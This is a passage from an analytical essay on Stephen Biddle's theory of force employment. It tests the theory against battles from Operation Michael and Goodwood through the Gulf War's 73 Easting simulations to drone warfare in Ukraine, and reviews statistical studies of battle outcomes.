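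Biddle considers German mass and the fog that hid the attackers as alternative explanations, but still credits tactics. His case is reasonable, since attackers earlier in the war had also chosen their sector and massed troops and guns there without breaking through. The Germans' local numerical advantage was partly a result of force employment, because they created it by concentrating, but they also needed enough divisions to concentrate. Operation Michael is good evidence that an army could break a trench line without tanks, but weaker evidence of how much tactics contributed.

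The breakthrough then came to nothing, partly because the Germans had to advance on foot across the old Somme battlefield, which they had devastated during an earlier retreat. As Roads to the Great War explains, its abandoned trenches and shell holes gave the Allies ready-made positions, and Allied reserves came by rail much faster than the Germans could walk. Ludendorff also changed the plan two days into the offensive, pushing west instead of turning north-west. *The German Offensives, 1918* finds no clear operational objective behind the changes of direction. By Military Wiki's figures, the Germans lost 239,800 men and the Allies about 255,000. Germany had gained ground of little value and lost nearly as many men as its enemies, who could bear such losses better.

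### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

Six weeks after D-Day, British and Canadian troops were still fighting for the city of Caen in Normandy. In Operation Goodwood, three armoured divisions tried to take the rest of the city and the Bourguébus Ridge to its south after a heavy bombing raid. HistoryNet puts the attacking force at 1,200 tanks and five infantry divisions. The Germans had several thousand infantry, 330 tanks and assault guns, 150 anti-tank guns, and 350 mortars and artillery pieces. The British had 3.6 times as much armour as the Germans, the same ratio as the German advantage in divisions over Gough.

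The German defences went back more than five miles, further than British intelligence believed, and the Germans had hidden them well and kept strong reserves behind them. Biddle describes the British attack as the opposite of the modern system. Massed tanks advanced on a narrow front across exposed ground, with little help from infantry and artillery. British attacks in this period were usually narrow, as Weapons and Warfare observes, and German commanders could close a small gap just by moving reserves to it.

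After three days, the British held all of Caen and had drawn German reinforcements to the area, but they had not made the breakthrough some people expected, according to History of War's *Operation Goodwood, 18-20 July 1944*. The British lost 400 tanks, 253 of them knocked out, and the Germans lost 140 to 150, according to doc.surf's *Operation Goodwood*. The British lost a third of the tanks they had committed, and nearly three tanks for every one the Germans lost.

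Historians disagree about whether this attack was a failure. General Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, may have wanted only a limited advance that would tie down German armour. Biddle rejects this explanation, and the heavy tank losses support him, because a limited aim doesn't account for them. Better German equipment is another possible explanation. Posen and colleagues rate German tanks and anti-tank weapons as substantially superior in 1944, though they rate British artillery above German. Tank technology could therefore explain part of the result, but Biddle disputes that it was the main reason.

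There is disagreement over the standard criticism of British tactics, that the tanks failed because they had too few infantry to clear the villages. According to a dissenting account on Weapons and Warfare, bombing had largely neutralised the villages on the flanks, and the available infantry were enough to take the hamlet of le Mesnil Frémentel. On this account, they would also have taken the village of Cagny if the divisional commander, Pip Roberts, had not held back a planned attack. If this is right, the trouble at Cagny came from one general's decision rather than from the way the British army combined its arms. Both count as force employment, but only the general's decision involves the kind of judgment that matters for an AI adviser.

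Posen and colleagues conclude that Goodwood comes close to proving that material superiority is not sufficient against a competent opponent. The British had almost every material advantage an attacker could want but did nearly everything else wrong, while the Germans did most things right. The terrain may also have doomed the operation, and although Posen and colleagues doubt that the British would have succeeded on better ground, they can't rule it out. They wanted to compare Goodwood with a battle in which a materially superior attacker did most things right against a competent defender. The American breakthrough in Operation Cobra a week later should have been that battle, but the German commander made several uncharacteristic mistakes, so it doesn't show what good tactics and superior numbers achieve against a defender who makes none.

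### What the theory covers

Biddle limits the theory to medium- and high-intensity land war since about 1900 between forces that fight for territory. Medium intensity covers wars such as those between Israel and its neighbours, and high intensity means conventional war between great powers. The theory excludes guerrilla war, nuclear war, war at sea and the bombing of civilians. It explains operations, which are connected series of battles such as the Michael offensive, rather than whole wars.

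The exclusion of nuclear war matters because success is measured differently there. A defence that kills a third of the attacking tanks has done very well, but an attacker who destroys nine-tenths of an enemy's nuclear missiles may still lose several cities. The reasoning about exposure may well carry over to nuclear forces, since mobile launchers hide from fire much as infantry do.

### The 2005 roundtable and the objections

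In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on Biddle's book, with a reply from Biddle. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, welcomed the book as a major contribution. They observed that political scientists put power at the center of their theories but often make little effort to understand where it comes from. Since then, debate about the book has focused less on whether force employment matters than on whether Biddle has defined something that a sceptic could test.

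The modern system has about nine components, and an army can be good at some and bad at others, so a historian who knows who won can usually find one that the loser neglected. At Goodwood, for example, the lack of infantry, the narrow front and the halt at Cagny would each count as confirming the theory. Biddle responds that the components depend on one another. Dispersed troops need junior leaders who can act alone, and small groups can't move without suppression. His simulations of the 1991 battle of 73 Easting also provide some evidence that the components work only as a whole, since correcting just one of the Iraqi mistakes did not save the Iraqis. This makes the broad concept more defensible, but it doesn't settle how an analyst should score an army that is good at only six of the nine components.

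Analysts can measure some parts of force employment before the fighting starts. On 20 March 1918, an observer with access to British maps could have recorded how deep Fifth Army's positions were and how many divisions stood behind them. The formal model helps because its inputs are numbers for things like frontage and exposure rather than a general grade for skill. It is harder to know whether troops will keep to cover and show initiative under fire. Standard databases of battles don't record this, so Biddle had to use indirect stand-ins such as nationality in his statistical tests. He also lists the political and social obstacles to adopting the modern system but doesn't offer a full theory of which states will overcome them, which a planner would need to forecast the next war.

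Owens admires Biddle's book, but he thinks the most important criticism of it concerns strategy, because good tactics alone don't win wars. Most military historians consider the German army more effective than its opponents in the battles and campaigns of both world wars, yet Germany lost both because of Allied material superiority and its own bad strategic choices. Biddle can legitimately answer that he set out to explain operations, not wars, but that limits what we can expect from his theory. An army that is better at operations may also be more tempted to attempt an offensive like Michael, which succeeded on the battlefield but left Germany worse off.

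Biddle's book gives air power more attention than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its model calculates what aircraft can destroy by themselves, and Biddle discusses the air campaigns over Kosovo in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001–02. He concludes that long-range strikes are deadly to exposed forces and slow down everyone else, but rarely destroy troops who disperse and hide. In Afghanistan, ground forces still had to fight Taliban and al-Qaeda units that had learned to use cover. This conclusion depends on how well aircraft and their sensors can find hidden targets. Biddle says it would be overturned by a system that could reliably find and destroy any target regardless of terrain, but in 2004 he saw no such system coming soon. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that 13 years of progress in sensors already called for a reassessment. Since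 then, small drones have spread across the battlefields of Ukraine.

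## How the effect of technology depends on skill

Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood*, eight years before *Military Power*, that better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies by making mistakes more damaging. His evidence was the Gulf War. He thinks the coalition would have lost far more people if it had had only its new weapons or only its advantage in skill.

A defender who fails to hide his positions suffers more as the attacker's weapons improve. If the attackers are on foot, with light machine guns that reach less than 100 metres, the mistake hurts him but he may survive it. It does more damage if they have tanks that can hit targets at 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight. In 1991 American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and dust, and guns that could hit with the first shot at 3,000 metres. Against those tanks, a defender who made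 the same mistake could lose most of his force within an hour. But a thermal sight can't detect a tank that sits below ground level, and no tank gun can shoot through enough solid earth, so a defender who digs in properly cancels much of the improvement.

In Biddle's explanation of the war's result, the causes interact, so the effect of each depends on whether the others are present. A few modest causes can therefore produce an extreme result. Most other accounts of the war list several causes and treat the result as their sum.

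### Why no single cause explains the losses of 1991

In 1991, six weeks of bombing destroyed about 48 percent of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre. Around 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, and by Biddle's lowest estimate 600 of each fought back. Those vehicles, at least 1,200 in all, destroyed about 40 coalition vehicles. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, four times as many per vehicle.

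Better tanks don't explain the difference either. The US Marines mostly used M60A1s, a 1960s design without thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident opposing force with simulated T-72s, the best tank Iraq had. The opposing force almost always wins. (It also knows the ground, so skill isn't its only advantage.)

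The coalition's sweep around the Iraqi flank ended in frontal attacks on Republican Guard units that had already turned to face it, so the attackers didn't avoid the hardest kind of fighting by manoeuvre. They didn't always outnumber the defenders, either. At Medina Ridge, a Guard brigade held less than 10 kilometres of front against an American brigade of about the same size. The Guard brigade lost its armour in 40 minutes without killing any Americans.

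Biddle's argument is weaker on skill. The Israelis in 1967, the British who fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines who fought Argentine conscripts in 1982 all outclassed their opponents, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's in 1991. Biddle infers that a gap in skill can't by itself explain the coalition's low losses. But he concedes that such gaps are hard to measure, and the Iraqis may have been worse than the Italians or the Argentines.

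### The Battle of 73 Easting

At the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, three troops (roughly company-sized units) of the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) counts 65 American tanks and Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles that carry anti-tank missiles) against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry carriers. A sandstorm limited ordinary optics to 400 to 600 metres, and sometimes to only 100, while the American thermal sights worked at 1,500 metres or more.

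One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys, hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the night, after the Americans had beaten off counterattacks, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and American fire probably destroyed a second vehicle.

According to Biddle, the Iraqis made three kinds of mistake. They piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in. The piles were the only distinctive feature on a flat plain, so they marked each position from thousands of metres away. American crews saw their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle and out the other side. The Iraqis also failed to use their artillery to stop the attack or support their own counterattack. Finally, their outposts gave no warning, and a captured lieutenant said he first knew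 of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

Air power made the lack of warning much worse. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews that vehicles were targets, so they left many vehicles empty or only partly manned and ran for shelter when explosions began. Many seem to have mistaken the first American tank shells for another air raid. In one sector, about 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire. Aircraft had destroyed few of this brigade's tanks, and the storm kept them out of the battle, but the earlier bombing had reduced the number of Iraqis who were ready to shoot.

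The Americans needed skill to use these openings. They kept a tight formation through a long approach in the storm, and 182 of their 215 shots hit.

A survey team mapped the wrecks soon afterwards, and analysts interviewed the American participants. Few battles of the war have records this good. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Gulf War Records* (2017), the Iraqi strengths and losses in the institute's Gulf War data come from American intelligence estimates and some educated guesswork.

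### Refighting the battle on a computer

Analysts used these records to rebuild the battle in Janus, an Army simulation that represents each vehicle and weapon separately. Biddle then changed a few conditions at a time and compared American losses:

| Run | American side | Iraqi positions | Iraqi outposts | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | As in the battle | Sand piles | No warning | 2 |
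| A | As in the battle | Dug in | Warning | Almost 50 |
| B | As in the battle | Dug in | No warning | 5 |
| C | As in the battle | Sand piles | Warning | About 2 |
| D | No thermal sights | Sand piles | Warning | 39 |
| E | No thermal sights | Sand piles | No warning | 16 |
| F | No thermal sights or air supremacy | Sand piles | No warning | 40 |
| G | Strung-out formation | Sand piles | No warning | More than 25 |

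In run A the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The American equipment was the same as in the base case. The results changed because the Iraqi tanks waited in holes deep enough to hide even their turrets. Each commander watched from his hatch with binoculars, and his tank drove up a ramp to shoot only after he saw a target. At 1,500 metres the Iraqis could not see through the sand, so they stayed down and the Americans had nothing to aim at. The shooting began at a few hundred metres, where a thermal sight was little help.

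Better enemy positions alone raised American losses by three vehicles, and a warning to the enemy alone did not raise them. Together they raised losses by about 47 vehicles, compared with about three if the effects had simply added up.

Mistakes also mattered more against better technology. With their full equipment, the Americans lost about 47 more vehicles when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes. In run F, the Americans had no thermal sights or air supremacy and lost 40 of their 68 armoured vehicles even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. They could have lost at most 28 more if the Iraqis had corrected them, so the difference is partly a ceiling effect.

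Run G supports the claim about the attacker's skill. In that run, the American units arrived one after another instead of together. They still killed many Iraqis at long range, but too many were left by the time the Iraqis could see well enough to shoot back.

The runs also suggest how much the Iraqis could have gained from better decisions at headquarters. The lack of warning was the easiest mistake to correct. A one-word radio message would have been enough, or a rule to treat any outpost that missed its scheduled check-in as under attack, and any competent staff could have ordered that. But in run C the warning made almost no difference, because the crews still sat behind piles of sand in full view of the thermal sights.

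### How far to trust the simulation

In Janus, every crew performs as well as an American one unless the analyst introduces an error. Biddle introduced only two errors, so even his base case leaves out the Iraqis' poor gunnery and maintenance. The defenders in run A are close to an American unit in Iraqi tanks. Their success is evidence of what a very skilled defender could have done, but the real Republican Guard would have needed years of training to reach that level.

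The result also depends on how the defenders dug in. When the Army's analysts tried positions that hid the hull but left the turret showing, their results were much closer to those of runs B and C than to those of run A.

Another weakness is that the simulated Americans followed the same routes in every run. An officer who fought in the battle told Biddle that he would have made the same plan under all the conditions tested. But a commander who has just lost a third of his vehicles can stop and call for artillery, while the simulated force kept driving, so the figure of almost 50 is probably too high. The number of runs was also small. Christenson and Zirkle, whose reconstruction Biddle started from, could average only three runs per case. Their base case matched the vehicle losses closely, but the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones had fired 125. They blame poor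 data on how well American tank rounds hit and kill. More generally, two RAND analysts described the foundations of the Pentagon's combat models as a "base of sand", as the Dupuy Institute recalls.

Christenson and Zirkle also tested their own changes, and their results suggest a larger role for technology. Turning the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made little difference by itself. In clear weather, when ordinary optics reached nearly as far as thermal sights, the two sides lost about equal numbers of vehicles. When both sides had thermal sights, the Iraqis destroyed almost two American vehicles for each one they lost. When the Iraqi vehicles also faced the attack, they destroyed about 65 of the 67 American vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle conclude that American sensors strongly influenced the result.

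In a later reply to critics, published in 1997, Biddle suspected that Iraqis with American equipment but only their actual skill would have lost about as badly. Equal sights were enough to reverse the result in the simulation, but the simulated Iraqis could shoot accurately, so these runs don't test his suspicion.

### The dispute over the Gulf War

*International Security* published three critical responses to Biddle's article in 1997. Daryl Press argued from the battle of Burqan that skill alone would have been enough. Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack there without loss. Biddle answers that defenders have often done this, as an Israeli force did in 1973 when it stopped an Iraqi armoured division without losses. He says the harder thing to explain is how the coalition repeatedly attacked prepared positions with so few losses. This is a good answer about Burqan, but it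 doesn't explain the Marines' own successful attacks, which Biddle attributes to the aircraft overhead.

Press's evidence for the importance of technology was Wadi al Batin, where the Iraqis fired at close range and still lost. He believed the M1A1's armour made it nearly invulnerable whatever the defenders did, but the Iraqis destroyed four M1A1s there despite hardly ever hitting anything. Skilled defenders aim for a tank's sides and rear, where the armour is thinner. In the Second World War, 70 percent of German hits on American Sherman tanks struck there. The coalition also sent thousands of thinly armoured vehicles into close combat. Even with no M1A1s lost, coalition losses would have been far higher if the Iraqis had destroyed just 10 or 20 percent of those vehicles.

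*What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future* (Mahnken and Watts, 1997) instead credits the coalition's "situation awareness", meaning its better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield. It also credits the effects of friction, Clausewitz's name for the confusion and accidents that make simple things difficult in war. Biddle finds these ideas too vague to test, and points out that the Iraqis surprised the coalition in both of the paper's examples, Khafji and Burqan, and still lost. But the two explanations overlap, since thermal sights won the base case by letting one side see first, and the missing warning left the other side ignorant. Biddle himself accepts that a clear view of the battlefield is an important result of combining skilled people with the right equipment.

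Mahnken, Watts and the third critic, Thomas Keaney, give air power much more credit than Biddle does. They think it left the Iraqis blind, immobile and unable to co-ordinate. Biddle replies that about five Iraqi divisions, with at least 1,200 armoured vehicles, moved into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. He also argues that bombing can't explain why Iraqi engineers didn't know how to dig a tank position. When Iraq fought Iran for most of the 1980s, it faced almost no threat from the air, and its army was hardly more skilled then.

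Keaney also considered 73 Easting unrepresentative. It involved only about 100 of those 1,200 vehicles and 15 of the more than 80 kilometres they defended, but Biddle can point to similar results elsewhere along the line. The battle was very different from the collapse of the conscripts at the border, but it is a fair sample of the Republican Guard's resistance, the part of the war in which heavy coalition losses were to be expected.

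The critics' complaint that Biddle relies too heavily on one simulation is harder to dismiss. He answers that the runs fill only eight pages of a 40-page article, and that he rejects the rival explanations on historical evidence. But his theory counts either advanced ground weapons or advanced aircraft as new technology, and every coalition unit fought with its own side in control of the air, so the war contains no attack by skilled troops without new technology. It also contains no attack on a skilled defender. Those cases come only from the simulation and the exercises in the Mojave. The history makes an interaction between skill and technology more plausible than the rival explanations, but the estimates of how much each contributed come from the simulation.

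### Tanks and shells in Ukraine

Ukraine tests Biddle's prediction that new weapons change little when both sides are skilled, because both armies there have had years to learn and both have the new weapons. Military Times published Biddle's assessment in 2023, a year and a half into the full-scale war. He compared tank losses with those of earlier wars:

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
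|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, first year and a half | More than 50% each |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |

Few people called the tank obsolete in 1918 or 1943, so Biddle sees no reason to do so now. He made a similar comparison for artillery. He calculated that Ukrainian guns caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, using Ukraine's official estimate of Russian casualties and assuming that guns caused 85 percent of them. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Although drones were finding the targets and some of the shells were guided, the improvement roughly continued the past century's trend.

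Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt. America supplied Ukraine with HIMARS rockets in 2022, but Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide them, which made the rockets much less accurate. More importantly, soldiers on both sides spread out, took cover and hid.

The tank figures are weaker evidence than they look. An army that hides its tanks because drones would destroy them will report a low loss rate, even though the drones have kept its tanks from fighting. Losses can exceed 100 percent only when factories keep replacing tanks, as German and Soviet factories did. Judging how dangerous the battlefield is for tanks would require losses per attack or per hour in view of the enemy, which Biddle doesn't give.

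### Drones and the case for a revolution

Since 2023 drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in Ukraine. RealClearHistory's *Military Revolutions in History* (2025) cites estimates that they cause 60 to 70 percent of the total. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that Ukraine's drone units inflict over 80 percent of Russian casualties, although they contain only 20 percent of Ukraine's troops.

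The share of casualties caused by drones doesn't measure how dangerous the battlefield has become. If an army runs short of shells and uses drones instead, that share rises even if a soldier's chance of surviving the day stays the same. A high share also doesn't mean that each drone is unusually deadly. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small and for use near the front. They would have had to kill or wound 320,000 people to match the eight casualties per hundred rounds that Biddle calculated for artillery.

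Zagorodnyuk defines a revolution in military affairs as a change in which new technology makes established ways of fighting unreliable and forces armies to reorganize, so his argument doesn't depend on how deadly a single drone is. He excludes railways and the telegraph because battlefield doctrine survived them. The precision weapons of 1991 were scarce and expensive, so Western armies bought small numbers and relied on accuracy instead of mass, but an army can now have both accuracy and mass. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote one of the 2005 reviews of Biddle's book, now says on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* that war has entered an era of "precise mass".

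Zagorodnyuk also argues that air superiority no longer means what it did. An air force can drive enemy jets from the sky and still leave thousands of small drones flying a few hundred metres up. Once the coalition controlled the air in 1991, Iraqi crews had nothing comparable to use against American tanks. A weaker army today could keep watching and attacking from low altitude with drones after losing its air force.

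Longer-range drones challenge the modern system more directly. Zagorodnyuk describes a new class that strikes 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, where armies keep their headquarters, supplies and reserves, which used to be fairly safe. In the simplified race between attackers and reserves, halving the speed of both sides doubles the time each spends on the road in view of the enemy, but it doesn't change who wins. Drones therefore favour the defence only if they slow the attackers more than the reserves.

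Sceptics dispute how much the drones achieve alone. The US Army War College's War Room (2025) reports that most small attack drones hit armoured vehicles that mines or anti-tank missiles have already stopped, and destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles. This finding and the casualty figures can both be true, since a weapon can kill most of the soldiers without destroying most of the vehicles. But the finding suggests that armour still protects people and that drones depend on older weapons to work well. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine still needs armour and artillery, and says that earlier revolutions didn't make all older weapons redundant either.

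Biddle and Zagorodnyuk therefore disagree partly about what the word means. Biddle asks whether the results of battle have departed from long trends, while Zagorodnyuk asks whether armies have to fight and organize differently. Soldiers could change almost everything they do and, because of those changes, die at much the same rate as before, in which case both men would be right by their own definitions.

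They do disagree about the next war. Zagorodnyuk expects that armies that keep to the old methods will become unable to compete, however expensive their equipment. Biddle's theory implies that a highly trained army can still attack successfully by applying the old methods to a higher standard and adding new countermeasures. Melcher (2026) went further than Biddle, telling a US–Ukraine security conference that attack drones would soon lose their advantage because new counter-drone systems were arriving. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts that drones have brought a tactical revolution but doubts, for the same reason as Melcher, that they will dominate future wars.

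### Whether cover and dispersion still work

Kasapoğlu, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, writes that constant surveillance and precise weapons have changed both manoeuvre and attrition in Ukraine. RealClearHistory describes drones that fly into trenches, windows and vehicle hatches, and concludes that cover and concealment are failing.

Earlier weapons mostly raised the chance that an exposed soldier would die. Drones also raise the number of soldiers who are exposed, because a pilot can look behind a wall or follow a man into a dugout. In the earlier example, the new weapon destroyed 7 percent of a force that kept its exposure to 5 percent. If drones tripled that exposure to 15 percent, the force would lose 21 percent, but hiding would still save most of it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real exposure of troops near the Ukrainian front.

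The way armies fight in Ukraine is better evidence. Zagorodnyuk himself lists the spread of dispersed small-unit tactics among the main trends of the war, and armies would hardly adopt them if they had stopped working. According to Melcher, Ukrainians kept using Bradleys heavily in areas full of drones by taking many precautions. The Hoover Institution describes vehicles with steel mesh screens, explosive armour, jammers and systems that defend against incoming drones. These methods reduce losses but make it harder to mass troops for an attack.

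The modern system was meant to keep troops alive and let them take ground, and it now does the second less well than the first. Small Wars Journal contrasts the sweeping advances of 2022 with the positional fighting that followed, in which drones did most of the killing. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes the war's third year as one of minimal territorial gains, with greater losses of lives and equipment than Europe had seen since the Second World War. Attackers have to move, so they need suppression. That once meant keeping machine-gunners from firing, but now it also means stopping drone pilots who may be miles away.

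Poor tactics account for an unknown part of these losses. Most of them were Russian, and War Room describes Russia's continued reliance on "meat-grinder" assaults, which would have failed against older weapons too. An article in War on the Rocks compares drones to medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated because disciplined infantry had disappeared, and raises the possibility that drones owe their success to a similar weakness. This would match Biddle's claim about thermal sights at 73 Easting. Testing it would require a well-trained army with good jammers, interceptors and artillery to attack a defender with as many drones as Ukraine or Russia has. AEI compares the war to the Spanish Civil War, in which weak armies with a few early tanks and aircraft gave observers only a limited view of what those weapons would do in 1940.

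## What statistical studies of battles and wars find

Statistical studies pool hundreds of battles or wars and look for traits that the winners had in common, because a single war involves only a few armies and can't be rerun with better-trained troops. Their results conflict on whether numbers matter, and hardly any measure skill directly.

### Dupuy's scores for fighting quality

Dupuy calculated combat effectiveness values (CEVs) for many battles, as he did for Antietam, by dividing the actual ratio of combat power by the expected ratio. A CEV of 1.2 means that 100 soldiers fought as well as 120 similarly equipped opponents.

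Dupuy's best-known result is about the German army in the Second World War. He scored 81 engagements, of which 61 were in Italy, 19 in north-west Europe and one in Russia. According to the Dupuy Institute, he developed his model on 60 of them, used the other 21 to validate it, and put the average German superiority at about 23 percent. In his later article on technology and the human factor, he gives the Germans a combat effectiveness value (CEV) of about 1.2 against the Western Allies, and 2.4 for a German corps fighting the Soviets at Kursk. He estimates the British CEV in the Falklands at between 2.5 and 4.0, though from poor data.

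Dupuy also compared the casualties each side inflicted per soldier. As a rule of thumb, he expected the ratio between the two sides to be about the square of the CEV. The square of 1.2 is 1.44, close to the 1.5 he found against the Western Allies. The rule works less well at Kursk, since the square of 2.4 is about 5.8 and the corps's actual ratio was 4.6.

Dupuy wrote that German soldiers inflicted casualties at a rate about 50 percent higher than they suffered, whether attacking or defending, winning or losing. This figure of 1.5 became notorious in 1985, when the journalist Max Hastings quoted it in the Washington Post. Lawrence (2020), in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army*, recalls that some American officers attacked Dupuy over the claim, both professionally and personally.

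One objection is that the Germans did well because they were usually defending. A reader of Lawrence's post recalls that Thomas Nutter, a lawyer who wrote a long account of the dispute, took this view. Underrating the advantage of defending could easily produce the whole of the supposed German superiority. If defending multiplies combat power by 1.6 but the model allows only 1.3, German defenders of ordinary quality would get a CEV of 1.23 (1.6 divided by 1.3). But the same error would make the Germans look worse than their opponents whenever they attacked. Lawrence replies that he and Dupuy analysed attacks and defences separately and found a German advantage in both, which is a good answer to this objection.

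Casualties per soldier are a more doubtful measure. Another reader quotes totals from Dupuy's book *Numbers, Predictions and War* for a set of battles in the West:

| | Soldiers engaged | Casualties suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Western Allies | 1,783,237 | 47,743 |
| Germans | 940,198 | 48,585 |

The two sides lost almost the same number of men, so the loss-exchange ratio shows no German advantage. But there were 1.9 Allied soldiers for every German, so each German inflicted nearly 1.9 times as many casualties as each Allied soldier did. Dupuy's adjusted scores lower this ratio to about 1.55. Under Lanchester's square law, the gap would reflect German skill, but under his linear law, where more targets mean more hits, equal losses would mean the two sides were equally skilled. The CEV is less open to this problem because it also counts ground gained and missions accomplished.

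But every CEV, like the Antietam score, also contains the model's errors, as the Dupuy Institute's tests on First World War battles illustrate. At Yvonne-Odette, the model first predicted a win for the defender, while the historical scores amounted to a draw. The analysts then gave the Germans a CEV of 1.9 over the opposing American regiment, and the model produced a draw. The institute describes the result as corrected, and adds that it is hard to define who won. The second run shows that a skill score can make the prediction match the historical result, but it isn't independent evidence that the Germans were 1.9 times as good.

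Averaging over many engagements partly cancels out random errors, but not errors that always favour the same side. A CEV is also a ratio between two armies, so a change in it could come from either one. Lawrence notes that many German units had deteriorated by the end of the war, which makes it hard to tell Allied improvement from German decline. Still, Taylor, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, judges Dupuy's basic approach scientifically sound in a paper that the Dupuy Institute reprints. He thinks many critics mistook Dupuy's unsophisticated mathematical presentation for bad science.

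### Numbers and the loss-exchange ratio

Most statistical work on battles uses the CDB90 database, which Dupuy's research organisation compiled for the US Army. Biddle used a corrected version in *Military Power* and found that several measures of material strength did not predict loss-exchange ratios. He concluded that the standard measures of military capability predict real outcomes no better than coin flips. He was arguing against rival explanations more than directly testing his own, because the database does not record force employment.

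Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, looked for traits of states that might explain good or bad force employment. Their data cover 381 battles since 1900, but only 223 have complete enough records to use. They measured success by the logarithm of the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, and used regressions to estimate how much this changes with one factor when the others stay the same. In the table, a negative number means the attacker lost fewer men for each defender lost. An asterisk marks an effect that would rarely appear if there were no real relationship.

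| Factor | Materiel and democracy | Adding schooling, coups and culture | The same without culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share of the troops | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Attacker's share of the two sides' democracy scores | −0.22* | 0.36* | −0.11 |
| Attacker's share of the two sides' schooling | | −1.13* | −0.14 |
| Attacker had more recent coups | | 0.40* | 0.53* |
| Variation that the factors account for | 4% | 42% | 8% |

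The attacker's share of the troops and the number of tanks or ground-attack aircraft per soldier made no detectable difference in any version of the analysis. If the analysis used natural logarithms, an attacker with 60 percent of the two sides' combined years of schooling lost about 11 percent fewer men per defender than one with half. An attacker that had had more coups than the defender in the previous five years lost about 49 percent more men per defender than one that had not. Biddle and Long attribute the effect of coups to the purges and other precautions of rulers who fear them.

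Nearly all of the jump to 42 percent depends on "culture", which Biddle and Long measured by each country's main religion, and this makes the jump less impressive. The two strongest cultural effects come from very few countries. One is based only on the United States against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other on Israel against its Arab opponents. Biddle and Long admit that something else about these countries could be responsible. The regression mostly shows that knowing which two countries were fighting helps predict the outcome, and countries also differ in training, equipment, wealth and much else.

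Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, found by contrast that numerical superiority remained crucial in battles from 1600 to 1973. They modeled tactical success with a production function, as economists model a factory's output, with troops, leadership, morale and surprise among the inputs. They also found that the human factors kept their importance as weapons improved.

Biddle and Long trace the disagreement partly to the outcome each study measured. Rotte and Schmidt looked at who won, while Biddle and Long compared how many men each side lost (the loss-exchange ratio). A large army can lose as many men as a small one and still win because the small one runs out first. Michael Beckley, a political scientist who reanalysed Biddle and Long's data in 2010, therefore thinks the loss-exchange ratio is an unfair test of how much numbers matter.

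Rotte and Schmidt also included more than 200 battles from before 1900 and used the database's ratings of morale and surprise, which Biddle and Long left out as subjective. Historians who rate morale or leadership usually know who won, which could bias their ratings. If leadership had no effect but historians rated the winner as the better-led side in 70 battles out of 100, a statistician would still find that the better-led side won 70 percent of the time. Nobody knows how much hindsight affected the ratings, but this bias would exaggerate the effect of skill.

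### Wealth, democracy and the modern system

The political scientist David Lake started much of this research in 1992, when he reported that democracies had won 80 percent of the wars they fought between 1816 and 1988, while autocracies had won 43 percent of theirs. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies choose easier wars and also fight better, because free societies produce soldiers with more initiative and leadership. Desch (2002) replied in *Democracy and Victory* that the type of regime hardly affects who wins.

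Biddle and Long's results show that the second part of Reiter and Stam's argument is fragile. Democratic attackers do better in the first column of their table and worse in the second. Most of democracy's apparent advantage came from schooling, civil–military relations and culture, which tend to accompany democracy. Democracy still helps an army indirectly, but only if it produces those traits.

Beckley raised a similar objection to Biddle and Long. He kept their data and their measure of success but added one factor, the attacker's share of the two sides' incomes per head. Richer attackers had clearly better loss-exchange ratios. Schooling and the two cultural pairings no longer had significant effects, while coups still did and democracy still had a negative effect. The pattern was much the same when he replaced income with energy consumption or steel production per head, and when he limited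 the sample to one battle a month between any two opponents. Military spending per soldier added nothing significant with all the other factors included, so higher spending on each soldier does not fully explain rich countries' advantage.

Beckley's explanation gives skill a large part in this result, even though the result seems to count against it. He thinks wealth helps because rich states field better equipment and better-trained people. For example, Soviet tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so crews could train with their tanks only once or twice a year. A richer army can afford more practice. The effect of income therefore combines technology and skill, and a regression that doesn't include a separate measure of training can't separate the two.

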